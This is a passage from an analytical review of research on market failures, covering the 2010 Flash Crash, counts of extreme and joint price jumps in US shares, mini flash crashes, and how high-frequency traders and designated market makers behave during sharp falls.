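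Using data from 34 days in 2010 and 2011, Aldrich and colleagues measured how much an extra 2,400 contracts at those prices moved the E-mini over the next five seconds. The effect was at most 0.0135 basis points (hundredths of a percent). Even if it had repeated every five seconds for an hour, it would have added up to less than 10 basis points, while the E-mini had fallen by about 500. The order book was lopsided before the crash, but it had been about as lopsided on several days in late April and early May, when no crash followed.

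These averages can't rule out that some algorithm reacted to Sarao's orders at a critical moment. Aldrich and colleagues admit this, but point out that the same could be true of any of the millions of orders sent that day, in which case neither Sarao nor anyone else could have foreseen the result. Whether or not his orders were illegal, they look very weak as a cause of the crash, and the researchers conclude that the regulators' explanation fits the data much better.

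The researchers did find one problem that the regulators had played down. During the crash, reports of SPY trades reached the public data feed later and later. Once the delay hit 90 seconds, the feed began to mark these trades as late, and prices recovered almost immediately. Traders may have held back because they couldn't trust the data, much as a slow ticker tape misled investors in 1962. Alternatively, the delay may only have been a side effect of frantic trading. The researchers call this part of their work preliminary, but it casts some doubt on the common view that the five-second pause ended the crash, because the feed began marking trades as late at nearly the same time as the pause.

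The explanations are largely compatible. A market short of buyers, a large seller who ignored the price and intermediaries with small limits are enough to explain the first few minutes. The failure of arbitrage helps explain the final plunge, and automatic shutdowns together with stub quotes explain the penny prices. Stress and heavy message traffic do not seem enough on their own to cause a sudden plunge. On 9 August 2011 the Chicago exchange handled a record number of messages, and the E-mini followed a similar path over the same hour of the afternoon, but without the plunge.

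### How severe the crash was

The market's fall on 6 May 2010 was not exceptionally deep. The main indexes were already down more than 4% before the plunge, fell to 9–10% below the previous day's close, and ended the day down about 3%. The Dow's closing loss was larger on 28 May 1962, and more than seven times as large on 19 October 1987. The market-wide circuit breakers that exchanges adopted after 1987 did not trigger.

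The speed of the 2010 crash was new. The 1962 decline was similar in size but took about a day and a half, which gave people time to telephone their brokers. In 2010 the steepest part lasted four and a half minutes. Nobody at the mutual fund company stopped the program, and it was still selling six minutes after the low.

How broad the crash looks depends on the size of price move counted. Almost 8,000 stocks and funds traded that day, and many fell by 5%, 10% or 15% before recovering. Around 4% had at least one trade at a price 60% or more away from the earlier price. The market for these few hundred securities briefly stopped functioning. Over 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3 p.m. changed hands within 10% of their earlier price.

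The Flash Crash is mixed evidence for the claim that failures became rarer but larger. It was faster than earlier crashes and hit shares, funds and futures almost at once, but it was shallower than the 1987 crash and did far less lasting damage. Like the crashes of 1962 and 1987, it is famous because it was extreme, so it doesn't show how often failures happen.

The number of failures on 6 May 2010 depends on how researchers count them. The day adds one failure if they count market-wide disruptions, but more than 300 if they count price breakdowns in single securities. Those breakdowns all had the same origin, so treating them as independent would badly overstate the evidence. The day would hardly stand out in a dataset with only opening and closing prices.

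## Counts of extreme price moves in US shares, 1993 to 2013 and after

Researchers have counted extreme price moves in US shares over the years when computers took over trading, applying one definition to every trading day rather than relying on famous crashes. Breakdowns in single shares became much rarer, but sudden moves in many shares at once became more common.

### Breakdowns in single shares

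Gao and Mizrach (2016), in *Market quality breakdowns in equities*, counted "breakdowns", extreme falls in a share's price that reverse within the same trading day. They used the best buying and selling prices on any exchange for all US shares in two standard databases. Requiring a reversal excludes shares that drop 30% on bad news and stay down. This leaves cases in which few orders were left in the order book and the price soon recovered because nothing had happened to the company.

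From 1993 to 2013, an average of 1.03% of shares had an extreme price fall, or "breakdown", each day. The average was 0.34% in the last four of those years, so it must have been about 1.2% from 1993 to 2009. A typical share therefore went from about three breakdowns a year to fewer than one. Extreme rises, or "breakups", were as common as breakdowns and also became rarer. This suggests that the cause was thin order books rather than panic selling, since a thin book lets prices jump in either direction.

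Both kinds of event became significantly rarer after Regulation NMS, the set of rules that helped move NYSE-listed shares to electronic trading. Some of the low rate in 2010–2013 may be due to automatic halts in single shares, which began in June 2010 and can stop a fall before it becomes extreme. Breakdowns became rarer while trading became faster, but this doesn't establish that fast trading prevented them.

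The exact rate depends heavily on the definition. In an earlier working paper with the same title, Gao and Mizrach (2013) put the average for 1993–2011 at 0.64%. Adding two quiet years can't have raised it to 1.03%, so they must have changed the rule or the sample between versions. The finding that the latest years were below average looks more reliable, because it appears in both versions.

A daily average is also barely affected by single days when many shares fail together. Even if every share had broken down on 6 May 2010, that day would have added only 0.1 percentage points to the average for 2010–2013. The average could therefore keep falling even if the worst days were getting worse.

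### Correlation and high-frequency trading

Gao and Mizrach found that breakdowns were likelier when shares suddenly began to move together more than usual. They also found that high-frequency trading "Granger-causes" this correlation, as do ETFs. The term comes from statistics and means something weaker than it seems to. If C(t) is the correlation between shares on day t and H(t) is the amount of high-frequency trading, a simple version of the test fits the equation

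C(t) = a + b × C(t − 1) + c × H(t − 1) + error

and checks whether c differs reliably from zero. If it does, yesterday's high-frequency trading helps to predict today's correlation, even after taking yesterday's correlation into account.

A common cause can produce this kind of prediction. If investors grow nervous ahead of an interest-rate decision, for example, HFTs might trade more on Monday because more orders are arriving, and shares might move together on Tuesday because investors are selling the whole market. Monday's trading would then help to predict Tuesday's correlation without affecting it.

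Later papers sometimes drop this distinction. *Short-term stock price reversals after extreme downward price movements* (Rif and Utz, 2021) cites the 2016 paper as showing that crashes related to HFTs' activities became more frequent. The 2013 version did report that surges in high-frequency trading made breakdowns more likely, but the published abstract mentions only the indirect link through correlation. Breakdowns became rarer while high-frequency trading grew, so any harm it did through correlation was outweighed by the factors that reduced them.

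Better evidence about cause comes from Europe, where Chi-X, a fast trading venue that attracted high-frequency traders, introduced different groups of shares on different dates. *High frequency trading and co-movement in financial markets* (Malceniece, Malcenieks and Putniņš, 2018) used these dates to separate the effect of high-frequency trading from general trends in 12 markets between 2007 and 2009. A one-standard-deviation increase in high-frequency trading raised co-movement (how closely a share's returns follow the market's) by a fifth of its average level.

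They attribute 56% of this increase to HFTs using similar strategies, and about a third to market-wide information reaching prices faster. The remaining 9% comes from large investors, who trade many shares at once and prefer those that are easy to trade. Faster information makes prices more accurate, but Sornette and von der Becke had warned that similar strategies were a danger. The experiment measured everyday co-movement and didn't test whether it leads to more breakdowns.

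### Jumps in many shares at once

Calcagnile, Bormetti and colleagues (2015), in *Collective synchronization and high frequency systemic instabilities in financial markets*, looked for minutes in which many shares jumped together. For each year from 2001 to 2013, they chose 140 heavily traded US shares and took each share's price once a minute during trading hours. By their rule, a share jumped if

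|r| / σ > 4

where r is the price change over one minute (strictly, the change in the logarithm of the price) and σ measures how much the share had recently been moving per minute. They adjusted for the time of day, because prices usually move more near the start and end of trading. They also estimated σ in a way that keeps a single jump from inflating it much.

The threshold therefore rises and falls with how much the share has been moving. If a share usually moves 0.05% a minute, any change above 0.2% is a jump. If it has been moving 0.3% a minute during a panic, only a change above 1.2% counts.

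Jumps became less frequent over the period. The researchers repeated the count with thresholds of 6σ, 8σ and 10σ, and the counts declined roughly in parallel. If jumps had become larger relative to normal movements, the number above 10σ would have declined more slowly than the number above 6σ. So jumps in single shares apparently became rarer without becoming larger.

Their graph shows the number of minutes in which at least one of the 140 shares jumped, which can fall even if every share jumps as often as before. A hundred jumps count as 100 if each happens in a different minute, but as only 10 if they are bunched into ten minutes. Since jumps did become more bunched, some of the decline may come from the method. Gao and Mizrach's rate is an average across shares, which bunching doesn't affect, so it is better evidence that failures in single shares became rarer.

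Joint jumps, in which two or more shares jumped in the same minute, declined slightly, but broad ones became more frequent. In some years the broadest were up to ten times as frequent as in 2001. In 2001 broad joint jumps came mostly around 10 a.m. and 2:15 p.m., when important economic announcements come out, but by 2013 they were scattered across the day.

The number of shares that jump together roughly follows a power law with a tail exponent of 1.5, so joint jumps of at least 60 shares are only about a third as common as those of at least 30. The pattern breaks down near 140 because the sample contains only 140 shares. When the researchers used 700 shares for 2011 and 2012, the power law extended further, so the limit seems to come from the sample rather than the market. The tail was generally fatter in later years, although 2013 was slightly milder.

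### What became larger

If size means the number of assets affected, these counts fit "rarer but larger" for disruptions across many assets. They also fit the stronger claim that large events now happen more often per year. But they don't show that falls became deeper. On a quiet day, a hundred shares that each drop 0.25% in a minute can count as a broad joint jump. The Flash Crash was far deeper, but a count based on breadth doesn't distinguish between the two.

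A joint jump isn't necessarily a failure, either. If the Federal Reserve raises interest rates unexpectedly and a hundred shares fall within a minute, the market is working as it should. Calcagnile and colleagues didn't require prices to reverse, so their count includes such cases.

Broader jumps still matter to investors who own shares in many companies. Gains and losses largely cancel out when shares jump at different times and in different directions, but spreading money across them gives little protection if they all fall in the same minute.

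### Rival explanations

Calcagnile and colleagues hypothesize that the growth of algorithmic trading played a major role in the rise of broad joint jumps. Their data contain prices but don't identify traders, so they could not compare shares or days with more algorithmic trading to those with less.

The researchers tested whether the increase in joint jumps was just a result of faster markets. They estimated that shares took about a fifth as long to start moving together in 2013 as in 2001. Shares in 2001 might have jumped together just as often but over several minutes, which a one-minute count would have missed. So the researchers repeated the count with intervals of up to five minutes. Joint jumps of at least 30 shares still made up a larger fraction of all events in the one-minute data for 2013 than in the five-minute data for 2001. This is good evidence that synchronization increased,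 but it doesn't show why.

Higher correlation between shares could have produced the increase, and correlation can rise for many reasons, with or without fast traders. In a simple example, each share's movement is partly the market's and partly its own, and its own part follows a bell curve. The table shows how many of 140 shares would pass the threshold of 4 in a market shock eight times the market's usual movement.

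| Market's part of a share's variance | Average move, as a multiple of the share's usual movement | Shares that jump |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.5 | 8 or 9 |
| 25% | 4.0 | 70 |
| 40% | 5.1 | 128 |

In this example, when the market's part in share price moves rises from 10% to 40%, a market shock that used to make a few shares jump makes nearly all of them jump. This happens even though individual shares are no more volatile than before and large market shocks are no more common.

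Crises probably account for some of the increase in broad joint jumps, but not all of it. Correlation usually rises in a crisis, and there were two during these years. *Measuring Systemic Risk* (2022) tracks simultaneous jumps in financial companies' shares from 1996 to 2011. They became more common before 2007, peaked around the failure of the bank Lehman Brothers in September 2008, and increased again in mid-2011 during the eurozone crisis. The year 2013 was slightly milder, which fits this explanation, but broad joint jumps were still far more common then than in 2001, even though 2001 had a recession and the attacks of 11 September.

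Index funds are a stronger alternative explanation. An investor who buys or sells a fund that tracks the whole market in effect trades every share in it at once. Malceniece and colleagues cite research showing that a share tends to move more closely with others after it joins an index, even though the company itself hasn't changed. ETFs also help to predict correlation in Gao and Mizrach's data, and they reported in the 2013 version that ETFs broke down more often than other securities.

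The effects of index funds and fast trading are difficult to separate, because programs do much of the arbitrage that keeps a fund's price in line with the shares it holds. *Heterogenous criticality in high frequency finance* (2021) describes how such arbitrage can spread a crash in one share to others. *Mini Flash Crashes* (Laly and Petitjean, 2019) summarizes research showing that high-frequency traders tend to absorb other traders' orders when one share moves sharply, but not when several do. Index funds may give people a reason to trade hundreds of shares together, and programs let them do so within a minute. None of these studies measures how much index funds and fast trading each contributed.

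### How many joint jumps follow news

Calcagnile and colleagues compared joint jumps with 2,888 scheduled economic announcements made during trading hours. At most 40% of broad joint jumps occurred within 15 minutes after an announcement. The figure was almost the same for a five-minute window, so announcements that set off a joint jump usually do so quickly. The comparison matters because joint jumps that were simply reactions to economic news would be little evidence about the stability of markets.

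This fraction stayed roughly constant over the years, so if broad joint jumps became several times more frequent, those that followed announcements must have too. But the yearly number of announcements in the data only rose from about 150 to 260. Shares therefore seem to have become more synchronized in their reactions to news, as well as when there was no news. A constant fraction is also hard to reconcile with the clustering around announcement times in 2001, though there were few broad joint jumps that year.

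Some of the other 60% may also have followed news. 248 US shares jumped at 2:13 p.m. on 24 September 2019, when Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, announced an impeachment inquiry into President Trump. *Riding Wavelets* (Aubrun, Morel and colleagues, 2024) gives this as an example of news that a list of scheduled announcements misses. *Warp speed price moves* (2026) reports that the whole S&P 500 index also jumped very often after earnings announcements from individual companies such as Apple, Amazon and Microsoft.

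Even so, broader searches for news leave most jumps unexplained. Aubrun and colleagues checked jumps against company news and the main US announcements, and found that only 4.3% came within three minutes of a news item. *So Many Jumps, So Few News*, a 2024 working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, used machine-readable news about companies, industries and the economy. Most of the relevant news quickly led to a jump, but the vast majority of jumps had no identifiable public news behind them.

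Some small jumps may be false alarms, a problem that *Detecting spurious jumps in high frequency data* (2017) examines for 30 shares. If one-minute price changes followed a bell curve, a sample of 140 shares would produce about 860 "jumps" a year above the threshold of 4 by chance. But these would be scattered across different minutes, so chance can't explain why 30 or 60 shares jump at once.

### Whether jumps set off more jumps

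Broad joint jumps come in clusters. The more shares jump in one minute, the likelier another broad joint jump becomes in the next five minutes, and the broader it tends to be. Calcagnile and colleagues described this with a Hawkes process, a self-exciting model that researchers also use for earthquakes and their aftershocks. In a simple version, the expected rate of events at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ α × e^(−β(t − t_k))

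where μ is a constant background rate and the sum runs over all earlier events, which happened at times t_k. Each event raises the rate by α, and the effect fades at a speed set by β. Over time, one event directly triggers an average of α/β others. If this number is below 1, every chain of events eventually dies out.

The full model has 140 types of event, one for each possible breadth, and any type can trigger any other. Estimating every effect separately would take more than 39,000 parameters. The researchers reduced the number to three by assuming, among other things, that all effects fade equally fast and that joint jumps are most likely to trigger others of similar breadth.

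In the model fitted to the 2013 data, earlier events triggered an estimated 85% of the activity. The effect of an event faded over a typical time of 1.67 minutes. Each event directly triggered an average of 0.85 others, so each background event led to an average chain of 1 + 0.85 + 0.85² + …, or about 6.7 events, including itself.

They tuned the model mainly on how often joint jumps involving at least 10 shares followed earlier ones, then tested its predictions for jumps involving at least 30 and at least 60 shares against the data. The model fit well at 30 shares and somewhat worse at 60. In both cases it fit far better than a version in which they had shuffled the events into random order, so the clusters are very unlikely to be a coincidence.

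The 85% is much less certain, because the model assumes that outside causes arrive at a constant rate. If the Federal Reserve announces a decision and its chair makes a surprising remark a few minutes later, shares may jump both times because of news, but the model is likely to count the second jump partly as an aftershock of the first. The researchers also searched for the best parameters in steps of 0.05, and a change of one step noticeably alters the average length of a chain, which is 5 events at 80% and 10 at 90%.

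The estimate is consistent with the finding that up to 40% of broad joint jumps followed announcements. If an announcement sets off one joint jump and a second jump comes three minutes later, both follow the announcement, but the model can attribute the second jump to the first.

The model also doesn't explain why joint jumps became broader. The researchers assumed that breadth has the same distribution among background events as among all events, so the fat tail was built into the model. They fitted the model only to 2013, so it can't show whether jumps triggered each other more often in 2013 than in 2001, the comparison that would matter most for the claim about automation.

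### Counts after 2013

No published count appears to continue either series beyond 2013 by the same method. The closest are two studies by overlapping teams. Aubrun, Benzaquen and Bouchaud (2022), in *Multivariate Quadratic Hawkes Processes*, examined the shares of 295 large US companies from 2015 to 2020 and found an average of 4.5 joint jumps a day, with up to 68 on a single day. *Riding Wavelets* covers 301 US shares from 2015 to 2022 and reports 37,452 jumps. Of these, 16,127 belonged to 2,534 joint jumps, which involved about six shares each on average.

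That is only about 1.3 joint jumps a day, less than a third of the rate in the other study, although the periods mostly overlap. For *Riding Wavelets*, Aubrun and colleagues left out the first and last hours of trading, days with Federal Reserve announcements, and joint jumps involving more than 250 shares. They kept only the first jump in each cluster. These choices make sense for a study of how jumps differ, but they remove many of the events that matter most here.

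The tail exponents for breadth are also hard to compare, because they cover different sets of joint jumps. The exponent of about 1.5 for 2001–2013 covers all joint jumps, while those of 1.25 for 2015–2020 and 0.95 for 2015–2022 cover only jumps that the researchers classified as arising inside the market. The lower exponents therefore do not necessarily mean that the tail became fatter. The later data do show that broad joint jumps still happen, and that the shares in them usually move in the same direction.

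Aubrun and colleagues also looked for signs that jumps spread from share to share. In many of the largest joint jumps, at least one share had been unusually active beforehand while most others were quiet. They suggest that this share's jump surprised other traders, who then moved the other shares' prices. That is plausible, but their measure of earlier activity is noisy, and among a hundred shares at least one will often look unusually active by chance.

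Official records of trading pauses cover more recent years. Under US rules, trading in a share can pause for five minutes if its price moves a set distance from its recent average, typically 5% for large companies and 10% for smaller ones. There were 8,787 such pauses in 2024 and 10,763 in 2025, according to the LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026). Most were in smaller companies' shares. About a thousand large companies together averaged roughly 0.8 pauses a day in 2024 and 0.4 in 2025.

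The 2025 total is about 0.4 pauses a day for every hundred securities. This isn't directly comparable with Gao and Mizrach's 0.34% for 2010–2013, because a pause doesn't require the price to reverse and one share can have several in a day. Rule changes also make it hard to compare pause counts over time. Hughes, in *The Effect of Amendment 10 of the “Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan*, found that pauses became more than 75% less frequent after a change in how exchanges set the first reference price of the day.

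## Extreme moves lasting seconds and the part high-frequency traders play

The long-run counts of extreme price moves don't show who was trading, but some studies of moves lasting seconds or minutes use data that separate high-frequency traders (HFTs) from everyone else. HFTs often dampen a sharp move in one stock, but there is evidence that they amplify sharp moves that occur in several stocks at once.

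### Counting mini flash crashes

Most researchers identify mini flash crashes, which last seconds and affect a single stock, using a rule from the data firm Nanex. The price must move at least 0.8% within 1.5 seconds, over at least ten trades, without changing direction. Upward moves count too, and researchers call both kinds "ultrafast extreme events".

In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, Neil Johnson and colleagues (2013) found 18,520 crashes and spikes between 2006 and 2011, more than ten per trading day. People need roughly a second to notice and react to a price move. Johnson and colleagues argued that on shorter timescales markets enter an "all-machine phase" in which programs react only to each other, and that this feedback produces the crashes and spikes.

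The moves were too short for anyone to step in once they had begun. But their speed doesn't show that programs set each other off, because a single large sell order also executes in milliseconds, whether a person or a program sent it. If that order fills ten waiting buy orders at successively lower prices, the exchange records ten trades, which can be enough to satisfy Nanex's rule.

The rule also applies the same 0.8% threshold every day, although a move of that size was much more common in October 2008 than in a calm month. It doesn't require the price to recover, either. In *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018) followed each event for the next 100 trades. About a quarter had almost recovered after a single trade, but fewer than 40% recovered completely, so many of the events are not flash crashes in the usual sense.

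### One order or many

Braun and colleagues tested the feedback explanation on S&P 500 companies in 2007 and 2008. Their records gave times only to the nearest second, so they allowed two seconds instead of 1.5, and found 5,529 events. They measured the largest single drop in the best buying price during each crash and the largest single rise in the best selling price during each spike. If many small orders from competing programs had moved the price, it should have moved in small steps.

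In 57% of crashes and 60% of spikes, one step was at least 0.5%. In 40% of crashes and 45% of spikes, one step met the 0.8% threshold by itself. The researchers attribute these steps to single orders, which a person could have sent as easily as a program. They also cite an earlier study of similar data, in which about 68% of events began with an "intermarket sweep order", which typically results in one very large trade.

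This is a strong objection to Johnson's inference, though it leaves feedback as a possible explanation for the other 40% or so. It is less convincing as an account of what caused the events. The best buying price can also drop without any large sale, because market makers cancel their orders. Braun and colleagues also call an order "large" if it moves the price a lot, regardless of how many shares it is for, so an order for few shares can count as large when the order book is nearly empty.

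In their own example, Goldman Sachs had 124 events in 2008 and Apple only nine. Goldman's order book had many price levels with no orders, while Apple's was densely filled. Any explanation of the events has to explain why Goldman's book was so thin.

### Thin order books

*Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) repeated the analysis for 100 heavily traded US stocks in 2014 and 2021, with much more precise timestamps. The biggest price steps tended to come with relatively little trading, the opposite of what one would expect if unusually big orders were the main cause. The gap between buying and selling prices also widened before the average event began. The paper concludes that brief shortages of liquidity mainly drive these events, probably because traders cancel waiting orders. Most events happened just after the market opened at 9:30 a.m. or after it closed at 4 p.m.,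 when order books are filling up or emptying.

They also argue that it doesn't matter whether HFTs, other programs or people are responsible, since the pattern stayed similar even as HFTs' share of trading changed. Their data, which don't identify traders, can't support this. According to the estimates they cite, HFTs accounted for at least a quarter of US volume every year from 2006 to 2018. The pattern would look the same if HFTs had cancelled most of the missing orders each year.

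The two studies also allow a rough comparison over time, using the two-second version of the rule.

| Period | Stocks | Events | Events per stock per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007–2008 | 478 | 5,529 | 5.8 |
| 2014 | 100 | 585 | 5.9 |
| 2021 | 100 | 1,564 | 15.6 |

One stock inflated the 2021 figure. On 28 January, American Airlines had 444 events during a short squeeze, in which investors who had bet on a lower price rushed to buy the stock back. Without those events, the rate is about 11. The later samples also contain only heavily traded stocks and include trading before and after regular hours, so the increase may not be real. Still, there is no sign in these numbers that ultrafast events became rarer. Gao and Mizrach found that breakdowns reversing within a day did become rarer, so the answer for single stocks may depend on the time scale.

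### Trading volume and joint jumps

*Self-organised criticality in high frequency finance* (Turiel and Aste, 2021) compared trading volume in minutes when the price jumped with volume in all other minutes, using Apple's trades on Nasdaq from January 2017 to September 2020. Volume had a tail exponent below 2 in the jump minutes and above 2 in the others.

When the tail exponent is below 2, the variance is infinite, so a market maker's estimate of how much volume varies in such minutes keeps growing as more data come in. Turiel and Aste see the fat tail as a sign of feedback, such as HFTs passing the same holdings back and forth. They may be right, but important news could also cause both a jump and a burst of trading. Their result covers trading volume in a single company's shares, not how far the price fell.

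*Heterogenous criticality in high frequency finance*, their study of joint jumps in 300 Nasdaq stocks, is more informative about breadth. For each number of stocks jumping in the same minute, they ranked all 300 by how often they took part. The rankings for jumps involving one to four stocks had little in common with those for broader jumps, but above about five stocks the rankings hardly changed. This suggests that broad jumps are not just larger versions of narrow ones.

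The narrow jumps were mostly in volatile, thinly traded stocks. The broad ones often included Microsoft and Apple, which rarely jump on their own. A full order book apparently protects a stock much better from isolated failures than from those it shares with other stocks.

Turiel and Aste also report that broader jumps are more likely to include at least one of the 20 most heavily traded stocks. This is weak evidence because chance would produce the same pattern, a problem the rankings don't have. Five stocks drawn at random from 300 include one of the top 20 about 29% of the time, and fifty do about 98% of the time.

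The researchers suggest that broad jumps happen when high-frequency traders and other market makers withdraw from many stocks at once. They had no data on who was trading, so they couldn't test this.

### When high-frequency traders help and when they don't

Nasdaq's records for 2008 and 2009 do show whether each side of a trade was one of 26 HFT firms, though not which one. Jones used the same group to estimate HFTs' share of volume. Jonathan Brogaard and five co-authors used these records in a paper published in 2018, which is also the second essay in Sokolov's *Three Essays on Liquidity in Modern Markets* (2017).

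The researchers divided trading in 40 large companies' stocks into 45.2 million ten-second intervals. For each stock, they subtracted the price change predicted by the whole market's movement and kept the largest 0.1% of what remained. This gave 45,200 extreme moves, up and down. The average extreme move was 0.48%, about 17 times the average for all intervals. Two-thirds of the extreme moves happened from September to November 2008, at the height of the financial crisis.

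They then calculated whether HFTs, on balance, traded with or against each move. An HFT that buys during a fall trades against it and helps absorb the selling. On average, HFTs traded a net 243 shares against the move, but this average combines sharply different results.

| Stocks moving in the same ten seconds | Extreme moves | HFTs' net trading per stock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19,402 | 1,295 shares against the move |
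| 2 | 7,326 | 55 shares against (not distinguishable from zero) |
| 3 | 4,353 | 389 shares with the move |
| 5 | 2,210 | 288 shares with the move |
| 10 | 690 | 796 shares with the move |
| 11 or more | 3,584 | 1,684 shares with the move |

When one stock made an extreme move alone, HFTs absorbed about 6% of the volume. When two or more moved together, HFTs took an average of 549 shares per stock from other traders, or about 5% of the volume. Joint moves made up 57% of all extreme moves. If stocks had moved independently, only about 4% of extreme moves would have coincided with another.

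HFTs absorbed more shares when extreme moves were larger, taking 546 in the largest quarter of moves and 116 in the smallest. But when a stock made repeated extreme moves in the same direction on one day, they supported it through the first four, and then their support faded to nothing. Brogaard, Sokolov and colleagues found no sign that HFTs set off the moves. More HFT trading in the direction of a price change was followed by a slightly lower chance of an extreme move in the next ten seconds.

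The data have two important gaps. Nasdaq handled only 30–40% of trading in these stocks, so a firm that bought there might have been selling elsewhere. Nasdaq's records also leave out cancelled orders, as do the trade records from the Flash Crash.

### What the order books show

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority had data that fill the second gap. Aquilina, Eyles and colleagues (2018), in *How do participants behave during Flash events?*, used every new, changed and cancelled order for shares in 350 large British companies on the main trading venues from January 2014 to June 2015. They looked for moves of at least 1% that were unusually large for the stock, came with heavy trading, and reversed by at least half within 30 minutes. They excluded moves that followed news, triggered a trading halt or affected only one venue, which left 40.

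Large investment banks did most of the trading that pushed prices up or down. High-frequency traders (HFTs) at first traded against the move and later with it, but in much smaller amounts. If a move lasted less than a second, HFTs cancelled their best-priced orders and replaced them only after the pressure eased. In longer moves, they kept sending orders, but at prices further from the market. HFTs can therefore absorb selling and make the order book thinner during the same fall, which a record of trades alone would not show.

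The banks' role is hard to interpret. They accounted for 74% of trading during these events, but also for about 60% at ordinary times. Aquilina and colleagues could not separate the banks' own trades from those they made for clients, so the sellers behind a crash may often have been investors who used a bank as their broker. The researchers also excluded moves on a single venue, which may have removed many of the one-order events that Braun and colleagues found to be common.

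Desagre, Laly and Petitjean are more critical of HFTs. In *Revisiting the trading activity of high-frequency trading firms around ultra-fast flash events* (2025), they found no evidence that HFTs trigger the fastest price shocks, but found that HFTs make these shocks worse by trading in the same direction. They warn that the result depends heavily on how researchers identify the shocks.

The team's own drafts support the warning. In a July 2019 draft, *High-Frequency Traders and Flash Events*, they described HFTs' behavior during crashes as "virtuous". By the December draft, which covered 74 Nasdaq stocks from 2008 to 2010, they called it "ambiguous". Brogaard and co-authors studied almost the same market and period, so differences between markets can't easily explain the disagreement. The choice of events probably matters more.

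### Market makers with a contract

Trading firms can also promise an exchange to keep making markets. Bellia, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Do designated market makers provide liquidity during downward extreme price movements?*, studied firms that had made this promise for 37 large French stocks in Paris in 2013. All were HFTs, either specialist firms or parts of investment banks. In return for lower fees, they had to quote both a buying and a selling price at least 95% of the time.

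The researchers searched for falls that were too steady to be ordinary fluctuations. Their test is based on the ratio

μ / σ

where μ measures the trend in the price over roughly the last five minutes and σ measures how much the price has been moving over roughly the last 25. On a normal day, small rises and falls cancel out and the ratio stays near zero. It becomes strongly negative when most changes are downward. The researchers found 148 such falls, which averaged 1.35% over nine and a half minutes. They were therefore much slower than mini flash crashes, and few of them overlapped with the moves that a ten-second rule detects.

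The banks' market makers bought throughout the fall when one stock fell alone, but when many stocks fell together, the market makers sold in the final third of the fall and slower traders bought instead. Prices recovered by an average of 0.78% after joint falls and 0.33% after isolated ones, so joint falls overshot by more.

This agrees with the Nasdaq result, even though the market, year and method were different. But the 27 joint falls happened on only two days, so they are closer to two observations than to 27. On 17 April 2013, 14 stocks fell after the French government announced budget cuts. On 3 September, 13 fell without any known news.

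The contract gave market makers little reason to keep buying. The banks' market makers lost an average of about €2,800 in an isolated fall, while the exchange paid them about €25 for supplying liquidity. They could also meet most of the 95% requirement with prices far from the market. How little slower traders bought seems to have mattered at least as much. In other periods of extremely heavy selling they bought far more, and the price did not fall in the same way.

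Bellia and colleagues are more cautious in their published paper than in their 2020 draft, though the change is mainly in emphasis. In the draft, *High-Frequency Trading During Flash Crashes*, they wrote that HFTs "contribute to either cause or magnify" such crashes. In the published version, they say that trading by investment banks or their clients started most of the falls. Both versions cover the same 148 falls and count the banks' fast trading desks as HFTs.

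### How sharing market makers could change failures

These findings suggest how automation could make isolated failures rarer but joint failures worse. In a hypothetical example, the market makers in ten stocks can absorb a combined 100,000 shares a day. Each stock independently has a 5% chance each day of attracting a large seller, who sells 30,000 shares.

If each of ten stocks has its own market maker, who can absorb 10,000 shares, every large seller overwhelms one of them. If the same firms instead trade all ten stocks and can use their whole capacity in any of them, they can absorb three large sellers on the same day. A fourth pushes them past their limits, and they withdraw from all ten stocks.

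| | One market maker per stock | Shared market makers |
|---|---|---|
| Days with at least one failure | 2 in 5 | 1 in 970 |
| Stocks that fail on such a day | 1.25 on average | 10 |

Sharing makes failures far rarer but much broader. The total number of failures also drops, from about 125 a year to between two and three, so investors as a group are better off.

The benefit shrinks if large sellers tend to arrive together. Suppose bad news gives every stock a 50% chance of a large seller on 1% of days, and the chance is slightly below 5% on other days, so the average stays at 5%. All ten stocks then fail together about twice a year instead of once every four years, even though there are no more large sellers than before.

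Shared signals could have a similar effect. If many firms stop trading after about the same fall in an index, they withdraw together even if they still have room to buy. Turiel and Aste want regulators to ensure that firms keep separate risk limits for different assets and exchanges. In the example, separate limits would prevent the withdrawal from all ten stocks but would also bring back frequent failures of single stocks.

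### Limits or information

None of these studies observed the firms' limits. Brogaard, Sokolov and colleagues estimated how much HFTs might lose over the next ten seconds if the market moved against them. The estimate was $936 when one stock made an extreme move and just over $5,000 when more than ten did. They think this increase probably triggered the firms' risk controls.

That is hard to believe as it stands, because $5,000 is trivial for one trading firm, and the estimate covers all 26 together. Their real exposure may have been far larger, since the estimate includes only what they had bought or sold on Nasdaq in the previous ten seconds. But in that case, the estimate doesn't show whether any firm was near a limit.

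The best data on individual traders' positions come from India before it allowed algorithmic trading. Kozhan, Raman and Yadav's *Correlated Portfolio Inventory Risk of Liquidity Providers* tracks each trader across 50 large Indian stocks from April to June 2006. Traders who supplied liquidity managed their risk across stocks, so if they held too much of one, they tended to sell others that usually moved with it. Extreme price moves were more likely when these traders' combined positions were large, and when different traders had similar positions.

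The size of the effect is uncertain. When combined positions rose by one standard deviation, the odds of an extreme move in the next period rose fourteenfold under one definition of such a move, but only 44% under another. Kozhan and colleagues expect the effect to be stronger with computers, which make it easier to manage many positions at once, but they had no later data to test this. Their results show that similar positions can make a market fragile even without automated trading.

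Market makers may also sell when many stocks fall together because they suspect that other sellers know something about the economy. This is more likely when ten stocks drop than when one does, since the seller of a single stock may just need cash. A market maker who keeps buying from better-informed sellers will probably lose money. Bellia and colleagues favor this explanation, and most of the average fall in Paris was lasting, which is consistent with it. Trading records alone can't show whether a firm sold for this reason or because of position limits. Researchers would need to know each firm's limits and compare firms that were close to them with firms that still had room to buy.

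The two studies also don't compare HFTs with human market makers. HFTs already did much of the trading on Nasdaq in 2008 and in Paris in 2013, and neither study includes an earlier period. New York's specialists also sold into falling prices in 1962 and 1987, so HFTs that sell in joint moves may be doing what market makers have always done.

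## Sudden swings in Treasury bonds, sterling and crypto-assets

Government bonds, currencies and crypto-assets trade without the shared system that halts trading in US shares when prices move sharply. If fast trading makes failures larger, these markets should therefore be good places to see the effect.

### Treasury bonds, 15 October 2014

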